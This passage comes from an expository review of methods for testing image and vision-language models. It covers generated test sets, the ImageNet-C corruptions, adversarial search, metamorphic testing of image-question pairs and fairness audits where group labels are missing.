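Datasets that were designed for testing or statistically resembled photographs did not always give a good ranking. ControlFace10k, which was designed for testing, had an average rank correlation of −0.52, so it tended to reverse the order. CemiFace was closer to the real sets than MorphFace by FID, but its rank correlation was only 0.65.

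*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) also reports the same order of models on synthetic urban scenes as on photographs, in a smaller comparison with 50 images of each kind. Agreement scores were lower on the synthetic scenes. Together with the drone results, this suggests that rankings often hold for real images when the generated images closely match the task, but that each new test set needs its own check.

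### Generated and real images barely overlap

A generated test set says nothing direct about real images that the generator would never produce. Let c be the share of real images that it could produce, e the model's error rate on those images and u its error rate on the rest. The real error rate is

c × e + (1 − c) × u.

Even if a test on generated images correctly measures a model's error rate on the kinds of real images they represent, the error rate on other real images could be anything from 0 to 100%. If the generated images represent 90% of real ones and the model's error rate on that share is 2%, its error rate on all real images is between 1.8% and 11.8%. If they represent none of the real images, the test puts no limit on the real error rate.

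Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?*, examined how much real and generated images overlap. They took 10,400 ImageNet photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear, captioned each with a vision-language model, and gave the captions to four recent image generators. Three generators recreated the whole set and the fourth made 1,000 images. A classifier could tell the real and generated images apart almost perfectly.

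A classifier trained on generated images with correct labels and real images with inverted labels reached an error rate of at most 0.5% on generated images and 99.25% on real ones. This suggests that the two kinds of image overlap little, because otherwise the correct and inverted labels would conflict and no classifier could learn both.

A classifier that separates real from generated images almost perfectly may be using subtle traces that an ordinary bear classifier could ignore. Similarly subtle traces distinguish image generators from one another. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 to identify which of four generators had made an image, and it was right 100% of the time on new prompts. Texture measurements alone gave 99.76% accuracy. People choosing between two generators were right only 62.6% of the time, where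 guessing would give 50%.

Odunlami and colleagues also prove that good performance on generated images can extend to nearby real ones if neither the model's score nor the true answer changes too abruptly. For example, if a model's score for "bear" is 2 and can change by at most 4 per unit of distance, it cannot change sign within a distance of 0.5. A similar limit must apply to the true answer, and the guarantee covers only real images close enough to correctly classified generated ones. These conditions are hard to verify in practice.

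Ordinary training rarely produces anything like the classifier with inverted labels. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 models of 14 types on generated images and found that those that made more errors on generated test images also tended to make more on photographs. For the generator with the strongest relationship, a linear fit explained 92% of the variation in error on photographs (r² = 0.92). Error on generated images is therefore a rough guide to error on photographs, but the evidence is indirect for a model trained on photographs, because all 90 models were trained on generated images.

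### Testing on images from the training generator

A model trained on generated images can score well on new images from the same generator and still fail on photographs. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 classifiers on images of 200 ImageNet classes from 13 generators. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures was right on 97.9% of new Qwen-Image pictures but only 9.9% of real photographs. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older generator, the figures were 79.6% and 45.5%. A classifier trained on the same number of photographs scored 73.0% on real ones.

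The training and test images from Qwen-Image shared a narrow range of scenes and textures, so learning patterns that photographs lack raised the classifier's test score. A team that trains on generated images should therefore never use the same generator as its only source of test images.

A model trained on photographs would not necessarily show the same drop, from 98% to 10%, when tested on generated images, because it has not learned patterns specific to the generator. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on photographs did comparatively well on generated images, and that images from newer generators were increasingly easy for them to classify. For these classifiers, the greater risk is that a generated test set will be too easy and miss failures.

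More detailed prompts can reduce this risk. Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real images that have at least one generated image close to them in an embedding. Coverage rose when they replaced bare class names with detailed captions of real photographs. But the captions did little to correct the fine textures, so models that depend on texture, such as those that look for cracks or skin lesions, still need to be tested on real images.

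### When the generator ignores part of the prompt

If an image's label comes from the prompt, that label is wrong when the generator ignores part of the prompt. Suppose the prompt asks for a street without a stop sign, but the generator draws one. A detector that finds the sign will be marked wrong even though the sign is in the image.

Let m be the share of images with such a wrong label and e the model's true error rate. If every correct answer on those images counts as an error, the observed rate is

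(1 − m) × e + m × (1 − e).

If a model's true error rate is 5%, its observed error rate is 5.9% when 1% of the labels are wrong and 23% when 20% are wrong. If 1% of the labels are wrong for ordinary prompts and 20% for unusual ones, the model appears to have a failure mode on unusual prompts, although its true error rate is the same on both.

A generator can also hide a real failure mode by leaving out the attribute under test. If images that should show snow don't, the measured gap shrinks, just as it does when tags are wrong.

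The human ratings in *FineGRAIN* show which requests image generators often get wrong. On prompts written to be difficult, the five generators succeeded 21% to 51% of the time on average. None ever drew the right number of objects in the main counting test. They succeeded on 18% to 46% of prompts that said what should be absent, and on 10% to 50% of prompts about the position of objects. Four of the generators gave objects the right colours at least 93% of the time, but Stable Diffusion XL did so only 40% of the time. Because the generators are older and the prompts were meant to be hard, these figures do not estimate how often a current generator will fail on a simple request, but they do suggest checking numbers, positions and absences with particular care.

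Automatic checks of whether generated images match their prompts are not reliable enough to replace people. FineGRAIN's judge, which combines a vision-language model with a language model, agreed with human ratings on 67.4% of images, compared with 57.7% for an earlier method, VQAScore. For some kinds of failure, showing the vision-language model the original prompt made it more likely to approve a faulty image. It is safer to ask the model what the image shows without giving it the prompt, then compare its answer with the prompt.

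### A procedure for confirming a result

A team that has found a high error rate on generated stop signs in snow can check the result in four steps.

1. Run an unedited control. For edited photographs, this means regenerating each one with its original caption, as LANCE does. For images generated from text, it means using the same prompt without the snow. If the model also errs unusually often on the control, the generator is probably causing some of the errors. The control cannot reveal damage that occurs only when the generator adds snow.
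2. Have people check the labels. They should look at a random sample from both sets, including images the model got right, and record whether each shows a stop sign and snow without seeing the prompt or the model's answer. If they find no mismatches, the 3/n rule gives the highest mismatch rate that is still plausible.
3. Repeat the test with a second generator. Peng and colleagues found that generators differ in texture, layout and background, and that Qwen-Image draws larger objects than the other three they tested. If only one generator produces the failure, its habits are a likely cause. Two generators can still share a fault, such as a shortage of small targets, so agreement between them is not proof.
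4. Test a small matched set of real photographs. The snowy and ordinary signs should be similar in size, distance and lighting. About 60 of each are enough if the team expects error rates near 10% and 30%.

Suppose the model misses 35% of generated signs with snow and 10% without it. On photographs, it misses 17 of 60 snowy signs and 6 of 60 ordinary ones. That gap is 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 32, so the model also misses snowy signs more often in photographs. The photographs do not confirm the 35% error rate, because the rate for real snowy signs could be anywhere from about 17% to 40%.

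To choose between models, the team should run every candidate on the same photographs and resample the images, as Zhi and colleagues did, to see whether the same model still performs best. If the team cannot find enough photographs for either comparison, it should describe the result as a failure on generated images and keep looking for real examples.

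## Applying corruptions and adversarial search

A team can also make hard test images by corrupting photographs that already have labels. This needs no image generator, and the label usually stays correct, because a slightly blurred stop sign is still a stop sign. A stress test applies a fixed list of conditions, such as three levels of fog, to every image and measures the error rate under each. An adversarial search instead looks for the change, within set limits, that most worsens the model's output on each image.

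### Graded corruptions and the ImageNet-C score

The best-known stress test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Its 15 corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, simulated snow, frost and fog, and digital damage such as heavy JPEG compression. Each corruption has five severity levels, so every validation photograph has 75 corrupted copies.

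Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If E(s, c) is the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) for the model / Σₛ E(s, c) for AlexNet.

A model's corruption error is the sum of its error rates at five levels of a corruption, divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mCE is the mean corruption error over the 15 corruptions. Suppose a model's error rates under five levels of blur are 30%, 35%, 45%, 60% and 75%, and AlexNet's are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. The model's corruption error for blur is 245/395, or 62%. This figure is relative to AlexNet, while the model's average error rate under blur is 49%.

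A second version of the score first subtracts each model's error on undamaged images, so it counts only the errors that the damage adds. If the model errs on 20% of undamaged images and AlexNet on 45%, the score is (245 − 100)/(395 − 225), or 85%. Most of the model's apparent advantage under blur therefore came from being better on all images. Hendrycks and Dietterich found the same pattern in real networks, where this relative score hardly improved from AlexNet to the ResNets.

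ImageNet-C is now mainly useful for comparing a classifier with older published results. Developers have had its images since 2019 and often train on similar noise and blur, so a classifier that scores well may do less well on other kinds of corruption. The mCE also averages 75 conditions, most of which may be irrelevant to a particular use.

### Choosing severities and reporting the results

The severities in ImageNet-C are settings of image-processing programs and don't correspond to measured conditions. A team with a particular use in mind can choose its own. For fog, a standard physical model is

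pixel = t × original + (1 − t) × fog colour, with t = e^(−βd),

where d is the distance to the object and β is the density of the fog. Visibility in metres is about 3/β. At a visibility of 150 metres, β is 0.02, so a sign 25 metres away keeps 61% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance and would treat both signs alike. A team that knows the distances could take typical visibilities from weather records for its routes and test at those values.

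The results should show error by severity and by slice. The table gives invented miss rates for a stop-sign detector, assuming that 10% of signs are distant.

| Fog | Share of driving time | Near signs missed | Distant signs missed | All signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2% | 8% | 2.6% |
| Light | 6% | 2% | 15% | 3.3% |
| Moderate | 3% | 4% | 40% | 7.6% |
| Dense | 1% | 12% | 80% | 18.8% |

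In moderate fog, the detector misses 7.6% of signs overall but 40% of distant signs. The average miss rate across conditions also depends heavily on how they are weighted. For distant signs, it is 45% if the three levels of fog count equally, as severities do in ImageNet-C, but 10% if each row of the table is weighted by its share of driving time. The second figure is closer to what drivers would experience, but it doesn't show that the detector misses most distant signs during 1% of driving time, so it should not replace the table.

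Two hundred photographs of signs, each shown at three levels of fog, still count as 200 independent images in a confidence interval, not 600. But because every level uses the same photographs, differences between levels can't come from the choice of photographs.

At the highest severity, people should also check whether they can still see the sign. If they can't, a miss reveals little about the detector. Artificial fog only imitates real fog, so a large effect still needs confirming on photographs taken in real fog.

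### Searching for the worst small change

An adversarial search needs a limit on how much it may change an image. The usual limit, ε, applies to every pixel value separately. For an image x with the correct answer y, the search looks for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where f is the model and L is its loss. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made one way of searching standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Projected gradient descent resembles ZOOM's search but changes pixel values instead of named attributes. It repeats the step

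x′ ← clip(x′ + α × sign(∇L), x − ε, x + ε).

It moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any value that has passed the limit or left the valid range for an image.

Suppose an image has three pixel values, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.70, and a model answers "stop sign" when the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.4 is positive. The score is 0.10, so the model correctly answers "stop sign". The loss rises as the score falls, so the search lowers the first and third values and raises the second. With α = 0.02, one step changes the values to 0.48, 0.42 and 0.68. The score is now −0.02, so the model no longer answers "stop sign". If ε is 0.03, a second step would lower the first value to 0.46, which is more than 0.03 from 0.50, so the clip would set it to 0.47.

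Real images have far more values, so tiny changes can add up. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose a linear model gives each one a weight of 0.001 or −0.001. Changing every value by 0.01 in the worst direction lowers the score by 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 1.5. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by only √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 0.004. An image with a score of 0.5 would fail under the search, but for random noise to cause the same failure, it would have to move the score by about 130 times its typical amount. Neural networks aren't linear, but this difference is a large part of why they can be stable under noise and still fail under a search.

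An adversarial failure therefore shows that a small change to an image, often too small for people to see, can turn the model's right answer into a wrong one. That matters when someone has a reason to tamper with the image. It is weak evidence of how often ordinary users meet errors, because the changes caused by cameras and weather aren't chosen using the model's gradients. Passing the test doesn't show that such errors are rare, either. Real fog, for example, changes many pixel values by much more than the usual ε, so the search doesn't cover it.

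Testers usually report accuracy at several values of ε, counting an image as correct only if the search finds no harmful change. This accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, since a better search might find harmful changes that the first one missed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine published defences and found that seven had gradients that made the search unreliable. Better searches broke six of the seven completely and one partly, so it is worth comparing several kinds of search, including one that doesn't use gradients.

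### Photographs selected because a model failed

Adversarial filtering selects hard cases from existing photographs. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-A by collecting photographs from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr and removing those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. This left 7,500 photographs in 200 classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classified only about 2% of them correctly.

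The photographs are real, so image editing can't have caused the errors. But selecting images that a model gets wrong lowers scores by itself, as with ImageNet-D, and it can also give equally accurate models different scores. Suppose three models each misclassify 2,000 of 10,000 photographs, and the filter keeps the 2,000 that the first model gets wrong. The second model, which was trained in a similar way, gets 1,600 of those wrong, and the third gets 600 wrong. The models' accuracies on the filtered set are 0%, 20% and 70%, although all three score 80% on the full collection.

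Filtering also raises the share of wrong labels. If 100 of the 10,000 photographs are mislabelled and the filtering model misclassifies a fifth of the rest, filtering keeps 1,980 genuine errors and nearly all the mislabelled photographs. The mislabelled share rises from 1% to about 5%, so people need to check the labels after filtering as well as before.

### Changing the image and the question together

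Vision-language models take a question along with the image, so testers can vary both. The new input often has no labelled answer. Metamorphic testing works without one by checking whether a model's answers to related inputs differ only as expected. For example, mirroring a photograph should leave the number of cars unchanged, and removing one car should lower it by one. If the answers break either rule, at least one of them is wrong. But a model that always counts one car too many passes both checks, so the method works best when the correct answer to the original input is known.

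The relation also has to hold in the first place. An edit to a photograph can make a statement about it false, and a paraphrase can change what a question asks. Duan, Lin and Yang (2026), in *VLTEST*, built a tool that checks this for every failure it reports. VLTest starts from an image and a text that the model handles correctly and tests four inputs:

- the original image with the original text
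- a changed image with the original text
- the original image with a changed text
- the changed image with the changed text.

To change an image, the program encodes it as a 32-by-32 grid of entries from a fixed visual vocabulary, replaces the 15 most frequent entries with others, and decodes the result. Encoding and decoding can alter details even when no entries are replaced, so the program also encodes and decodes the "original" image in all four inputs. For the text, the program paraphrases sentences and swaps individual words. Filters then discard changes that seem likely to alter the correct answer.

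When the model's answer differs from the reference, a separate vision-language model, Llama-4-Maverick, acts as judge. It first decides whether the changed input still has the same correct answer, without seeing the tested model's answer. It then decides whether that answer is wrong.

In one case, the image change shifted the shading of some donuts, and the text change turned "What color are the donuts?" into "Which color do these donuts have?" The model answered "brown" for the original input and when only one change was made, but "yellow" when both were made.

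Duan and colleagues ran the main experiment on six pairs of a task and a model trained for it. Of 148,314 answers that differed from the reference, the judge confirmed 81.7% as failures. In 14.8% of cases, the correct answer had changed, so the different answer may have been right. Most of the rest were invalid inputs or correct answers worded differently. Counting every different answer as a failure would have overstated the number of failures by 22%.

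For inputs with both changes, the check rejected 22.5% of 110,152 candidates. It rejected 19.7% because of the combined input itself and 2.8% because of the tests with only one change. The second figure is low partly because VLTest is designed to first try combinations whose two halves the model has already answered acceptably. In 8.3% of all candidates, the two changes together altered the correct answer although neither did so alone, which testing each change separately could not reveal.

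A model can fail when the image and text are both changed because two ordinary weaknesses add up, even if it has no special problem with combinations. If the correct answer leads the wrong one by 1.0 on the original input, 0.4 with only the image changed and 0.3 with only the text changed, the two changes reduce the lead by 0.6 and 0.7. Adding these losses predicts a lead of 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.3, which is already a failure. Only 16.5% of the combined failures that Duan and colleagues could analyse went beyond this kind of addition, and the rest look additive.

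Human annotators agreed with 89% to 95% of the sampled failures from VLTest's default version, depending on the task and type of failure. The samples were small. For combined failures on statements about pairs of images, agreement was 89.5%, with an interval from 75% to 97%.

VLTest also found combined failures in four general-purpose models, at rates of 112 to 250 per 1,000 combined tests. The two commercial models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are no longer recent, and each had only 38 to 45 starting inputs per task. These rates don't estimate how often users encounter errors, because the program tries many variants of the same few inputs. Duan and colleagues also advise against using the rates to rank models, because each model's tests start from the inputs it answers correctly.

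### Counting the parts of altered objects

VLTest looks for changes that should leave the answer the same. A complementary test makes changes that should alter the answer and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a leg to images of animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo, or a row to a chessboard, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" People reviewed the generated images and rejected unclear ones.

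Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual version of the object. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.12%. One of the seven tasks raises the overall average because it consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which the models scored 50.87%, about what guessing would give. Without that task, the average is 11.4%.

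The perfect score on unaltered images doesn't prove that the models can count legs, since they could answer "four" from memory. Vo and colleagues provide better evidence by training a simple classifier on the output of the image encoder in LLaVA-OneVision, a small public model. The classifier told four-legged from five-legged animals with 95% accuracy, while the full model was right only half the time and answered "four" for nearly every five-legged animal. What the model has learned about animals seems to override the information it receives from the image. However, the images of five-legged animals had gone through an extra editing step, so the classifier may partly have detected traces of editing.

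Removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests that familiar surroundings make the models more likely to give the usual answer. Telling the models to rely only on what is visible in the image raised average accuracy by less than two percentage points. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

### Results for newer models

Progress since then has been uneven. Vo and colleagues later measured 30.7% for GPT-5 and 17.7% for Grok-4. *Seed2.0*, ByteDance's announcement of its own models, lists 21.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 28% for GPT-5.2, 50.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.4% for Seed2.0 Pro on the same benchmark. ByteDance took the Gemini figure from a technical report and doesn't describe its own prompts or scoring, so small differences mean little. Seed2.0 Pro's lead is too large to dismiss, but the benchmark has been public since 2025, and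 a developer can train a model on similar images. Testing the models on newly altered objects would show whether the improvement is general.

The size of the problem also depends on the subject area. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) compares original and altered images in five such areas. The table gives its results for GPT-5.

| Area | Correct on originals | Correct on altered images | Usual answer given for altered images |
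|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of objects | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |
| Medicine | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |

On industrial images, GPT-5 did better on the altered versions than on the originals. Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model, did worse, scoring 88.1% on the originals and 53.6% on the altered versions. A team that wants a model to spot missing bolts therefore can't infer much from results on pictures of five-legged dogs and should test the model on altered pictures of its own parts.

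The question in such a test must not hint that something is odd. *Seeing is Believing* (2026), which uses multiple-choice questions, also requires every wrong option to be plausible, so that a model can't find the answer by elimination. In *CounterCount* (2026), each pair of images differs only in the part to be counted, and people confirm the count in both.

Image generators tend to draw the usual version too. When Vo and colleagues asked for an Audi with five rings, the generator often drew four. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that only 110 of 302 candidate images for counting were usable, compared with 120 of 135 for colour. At that rate, 100 usable counting images take about 275 attempts, and someone has to check each one. The project also regenerated its unaltered photographs with the image model that made the altered ones,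 as a control like the one in LANCE.

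## Measuring gaps between groups of people when labels are missing

A fairness audit compares a model's errors across groups of people, just as a corruption test compares them across conditions such as light fog and dense fog. For each image, the auditor needs the correct answer and the group of the person shown, and either label may be missing. Even with complete labels, the auditor has to choose which errors to count, and that choice can reverse the result.

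### Which group is worse off depends on the measure

Suppose a model reads X-rays from two groups of 1,000 people. In group A, 100 people are ill. The model catches 60 of them and raises 45 false alarms. In group B, 300 people are ill, and the model catches 240 and raises 70 false alarms.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 87.0% | B |
| Missed cases, as a share of ill people | 40% | 20% | A |
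| False alarms, as a share of healthy people | 5% | 10% | B |
| False alarms, as a share of positive answers | 43% | 23% | A |

If a missed illness does more harm than a false alarm, group A is worse off. When police use face recognition, a false match may do more harm than a missed one. Aslam and colleagues cite the case of Robert Williams, an innocent Black man whom police arrested after a system wrongly matched him to a surveillance image.

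Different measures also give conflicting results on real data. Bissoto and colleagues studied a detector of enlarged hearts that missed 40% of cases among Black patients and 57% among White patients. But it raised false alarms for 11% of healthy Black patients and 6% of healthy White patients, and its accuracy was 83% for Black patients and 87% for White patients. The detector therefore looks worse for Black patients if we compare only accuracy, but worse for White patients if we compare only missed cases.

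The AUC was nearly the same for both groups, at 0.86 and 0.85. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores within a group, so two groups with equal AUCs can have different error rates. For example, if a model gives everyone in one group a slightly higher score, that group's AUC stays the same, but more of its members cross the threshold for a positive answer.

Accuracy has another weakness, because it depends on how common the illness is:

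accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

Here π is the share of people who are ill, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom the model correctly clears. Overall, the heart detector had a sensitivity of 0.47 and a specificity of 0.94. If every group had these rates, the detector's accuracy would be 89% in a group where 10% have an enlarged heart and 83% in a group where 24% do. Prevalence varied by about this much across the recorded patient groups, so some of the accuracy gaps between them may be due to prevalence rather than to differences in error rates.

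Demographic parity compares how often each group gets a positive answer, without using the correct answers, so it suits questions that a photograph cannot answer. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) gave vision-language models pictures of faces with questions about hiring, law and healthcare. The gaps between groups in adverse answers were small in percentage points, but where such answers were rare, one group could receive them several times as often as another. Rates of 1% and 4%, for example, differ by three percentage points but by a factor of four. A small gap can also occur when a model treats every group badly, so an audit should report each group's rate as well as the difference.

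A gap can narrow because a model gets worse for everyone. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) tested ways of reducing gaps in predictions from US census records. One method sets separate thresholds for each group to satisfy equalised odds, which requires equal rates of missed cases and of false alarms across groups. When this method narrowed a gap by race or sex, accuracy fell by 13.3 points both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination of race and sex.

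*FairLLaVA* (2026) points out that the difference between the best and worst groups is also noisy. If a model's true accuracy is 90% on each of ten groups of 100 people, the largest observed gap will still average about nine points. The worst-off group is unstable too. In Tomar's study, it differed between two ordinary runs of the same audit 58% of the time.

### From Gender Shades to FACET and FHIBE

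In 2018, *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made combined groups, such as darker-skinned women, a standard part of such audits. They tested commercial gender classifiers on about 1,200 face photographs that annotators had labelled by gender and skin type. Aslam and colleagues recount that error rates were highest for darker-skinned women.

Checking one attribute at a time can miss gaps between groups defined by a combination of attributes. Suppose a model errs on 20% of darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, and on 4% of lighter-skinned women and darker-skinned men. If the four groups are equally large, the error rate is 12% for women, for men, for darker-skinned people and for lighter-skinned people.

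*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) extended this work beyond faces. Its dataset, from Meta, contains 32,000 photographs of 50,000 people in 52 roles, such as nurse, guitarist and backpacker. Trained annotators recorded each person's perceived skin tone, age group and gender presentation, as well as hair, accessories and lighting. They did not record race, which the researchers do not consider visually salient. For skin tone, three annotators each chose at least two neighbouring steps on a ten-step scale. Each person therefore counts under several tones, which blurs the differences between neighbouring groups.

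Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, found 98.4% of people with the lightest skin and 96.5% of those with the darkest when a roughly placed box was enough. It therefore missed 3.5% of the darkest group, more than twice the 1.6% it missed in the lightest. When the box had to fit closely, it found 85.0% of the lightest group and 80.4% of the darkest.

Other gaps in FACET depended on the role. CLIP recognised dancers more often when they looked stereotypically female, by 21.7 points, and gardeners more often when they looked stereotypically male, by 16.4 points. The detector Detic did better on young backpackers than older ones, but better on older trumpeters than young ones. An average over all roles would hide these opposite patterns.

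*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduces FHIBE, a Sony AI dataset of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, whereas FACET's annotators had to judge people from photographs. Participants also gave consent, received payment and can withdraw their images. The photographs and fixed costs came to about $758,500, or $74 per published image, and 25 researchers, engineers and managers also spent time on the project.

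FHIBE's detailed labels helped explain several gaps. Face detectors did worse on people with he/him pronouns, and baldness was an important reason for one detector. Models that outline the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because they performed poorly on grey and white facial hair. Models that check whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people with she/her pronouns, whose hairstyles varied more between photographs. A developer could respond to this last result by making the model less sensitive to hairstyle, without collecting more photographs of women.

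Person detectors were more accurate for darker skin on FHIBE and for lighter skin on FACET. Xiang and colleagues found that pose, contact with other people and the number of visible body points all affected detection. Among FHIBE images with many visible body points, accuracy did not differ significantly by skin tone. This suggests that part of the gap comes from how much of the body is visible, although the smaller number of images may have contributed to the result. A gap measured on one dataset therefore depends on that dataset's mix of poses and scenes as well as its people.

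### What the named groups leave out

An audit can compare only labelled groups. FHIBE's participants are 18 to 75 years old, so it can't be used to measure errors on children. Xiang and colleagues also asked participants about disability, pregnancy, height and weight, but published only totals to protect their privacy, so users cannot compare error rates on these attributes. In FACET, just 95 people have a gender presentation outside the binary. Annotators could not judge the skin tone of 37% of the people in FACET. These may include people in shadow or far from the camera, whom a detector is also more likely to miss.

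Each added label divides people into smaller groups. FHIBE has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, with a median of nine images each. Even if a model makes no errors on nine independent images, its true error rate could be as high as 28%. Labels for lighting or blur can expose further failures, as in the audit by Aslam and colleagues, but they make the groups smaller still. That audit also tested several standard remedies, and none consistently removed the gaps.

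Makers of medical AI often publish little demographic data. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a review of 692 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved between 1995 and 2023, in which 3.6% of the official summaries reported race or ethnicity. For 168 devices from 2024, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% reported race or ethnicity and 43.5% reported sex. Reporting may have improved, though the two reviews may have counted differently.

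A study can also describe its patients without reporting how well the device works for each group. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 91.3% of devices had no reported bias assessment. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity for any of 20 products approved in Japan.

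### Groups that an algorithm finds in chest X-rays

Slice discovery can be used to look for badly served patients without group labels. Bissoto and colleagues applied it to a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays, using 22,281 for testing. They ran a simplified Domino that clusters images by their CLIP embeddings and the model's predictions, without using the correct answers. It produced 15 groups of 223 to 4,354 images. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded properties such as sex, race and X-ray view.

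Bissoto and colleagues conclude that accuracy gaps are larger between the discovered groups than between the recorded ones, but one discovered group accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the lowest accuracy is 0.76, and the range falls from 31 points to 16, close to the 14 points for recorded groups.

The model called nearly all the X-rays in that group positive. When a model calls every X-ray in a group positive, it identifies all the ill patients and none of the healthy ones, so sensitivity is 100% and specificity is 0%, whatever the patients have in common. Accuracy then equals the share of patients who are ill. This group is close to that case, with a sensitivity of 0.98, a specificity of 0.02, an accuracy of 0.61 and enlarged hearts in 61% of patients.

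This accuracy is also typical of the model's positive answers. The overall results imply that about 15% of the test patients have an enlarged heart and that about 58% of the model's positive answers are right, so a random sample of positive answers would have a slightly lower accuracy than the "worst" group.

The group's AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.86 overall, the only significant AUC gap in the study. But keeping only the images with high scores lowers AUC, because it removes the easy comparisons between clearly ill and clearly healthy patients. If the scores of ill and healthy patients follow two bell curves that match the model's overall results, the AUC among positive predictions alone is about 0.68, so selecting images by prediction is enough to explain the low figure.

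Moving positive answers into one group also lowers the sensitivity of the others. Suppose 100 men have enlarged hearts and the model catches 47 of them. If the algorithm moves 40 of those 47 to the group of positive answers, the model caught only seven of the remaining 60. Sensitivity among the remaining men is 12%, down from 47%, although the model is no worse for men.

This problem affects one of the study's recommendations. Bissoto and colleagues found a sensitivity of 0.10 in a group associated with men with a high body mass index (BMI), and suggest flagging such patients for manual assessment. But sensitivity was 0.48 among all men and 0.47 among patients with a BMI above 40, about the same as in the whole test set. They do not report sensitivity specifically for men with a high BMI. The published rates imply that about 7% of negative answers in the discovered group were wrong, compared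 with about 9% overall. An auditor can avoid the problem by comparing the share of wrong answers between groups, separately for positive and negative answers.

Some results are more convincing. In a test with planted failures, Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, each on 80% of positive images and 20% of negative ones. The algorithm separated all four combinations without labels for either mark, and its groups reflected the true differences in accuracy. It can therefore find real groups, at least when the bias is strong. It also largely separated front and side views on the unaltered X-rays, which is unlikely to come from the predictions.

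One group of side views had both a lower sensitivity (0.36) and a lower specificity (0.93) than the whole test set. A different share of positive answers would raise one rate and lower the other, so it cannot explain a drop in both. But the drop in specificity is only one point, which is within the margin of error.

The evidence that pacemakers mislead the model is mixed. Bissoto and colleagues suspected that they do, and many pacemakers appeared in a group with an accuracy of 0.76. But balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 70.0% on pacemaker cases, the same as on the whole test set. Retraining with the discovered group as a label raised balanced accuracy on pacemaker cases to 73.2%, but pacemaker labels covered only 200 test images, too few to confirm such a small gain.

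Giving the predictions more weight makes the gaps larger, as Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* when they raised γ, which sets that weight. With γ = 50, they found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions on which the model was 5% accurate. At least 684 of the 738 must have been benign lesions classified as malignant, so the algorithm had mostly grouped one kind of error together.

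Clustering without predictions gives a fairer test. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) clustered skin photographs by embeddings alone. AUC ranged from 0.61 to 0.82 across the six clusters that contained both benign and malignant lesions. Gaps can therefore appear between visual groups even when the groups are formed without predictions. But the embeddings came from a network trained on the diagnoses, and the share of malignant lesions varied from 3% to 66% across those clusters, so some of the same distortion may remain.

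Visual clusters also cannot replace demographic groups. Masroor and colleagues found only weak overlap between their clusters and sex, age or skin type. An auditor still needs labels for sex to check whether a model works equally well for women and men.

### Guessing race or gender

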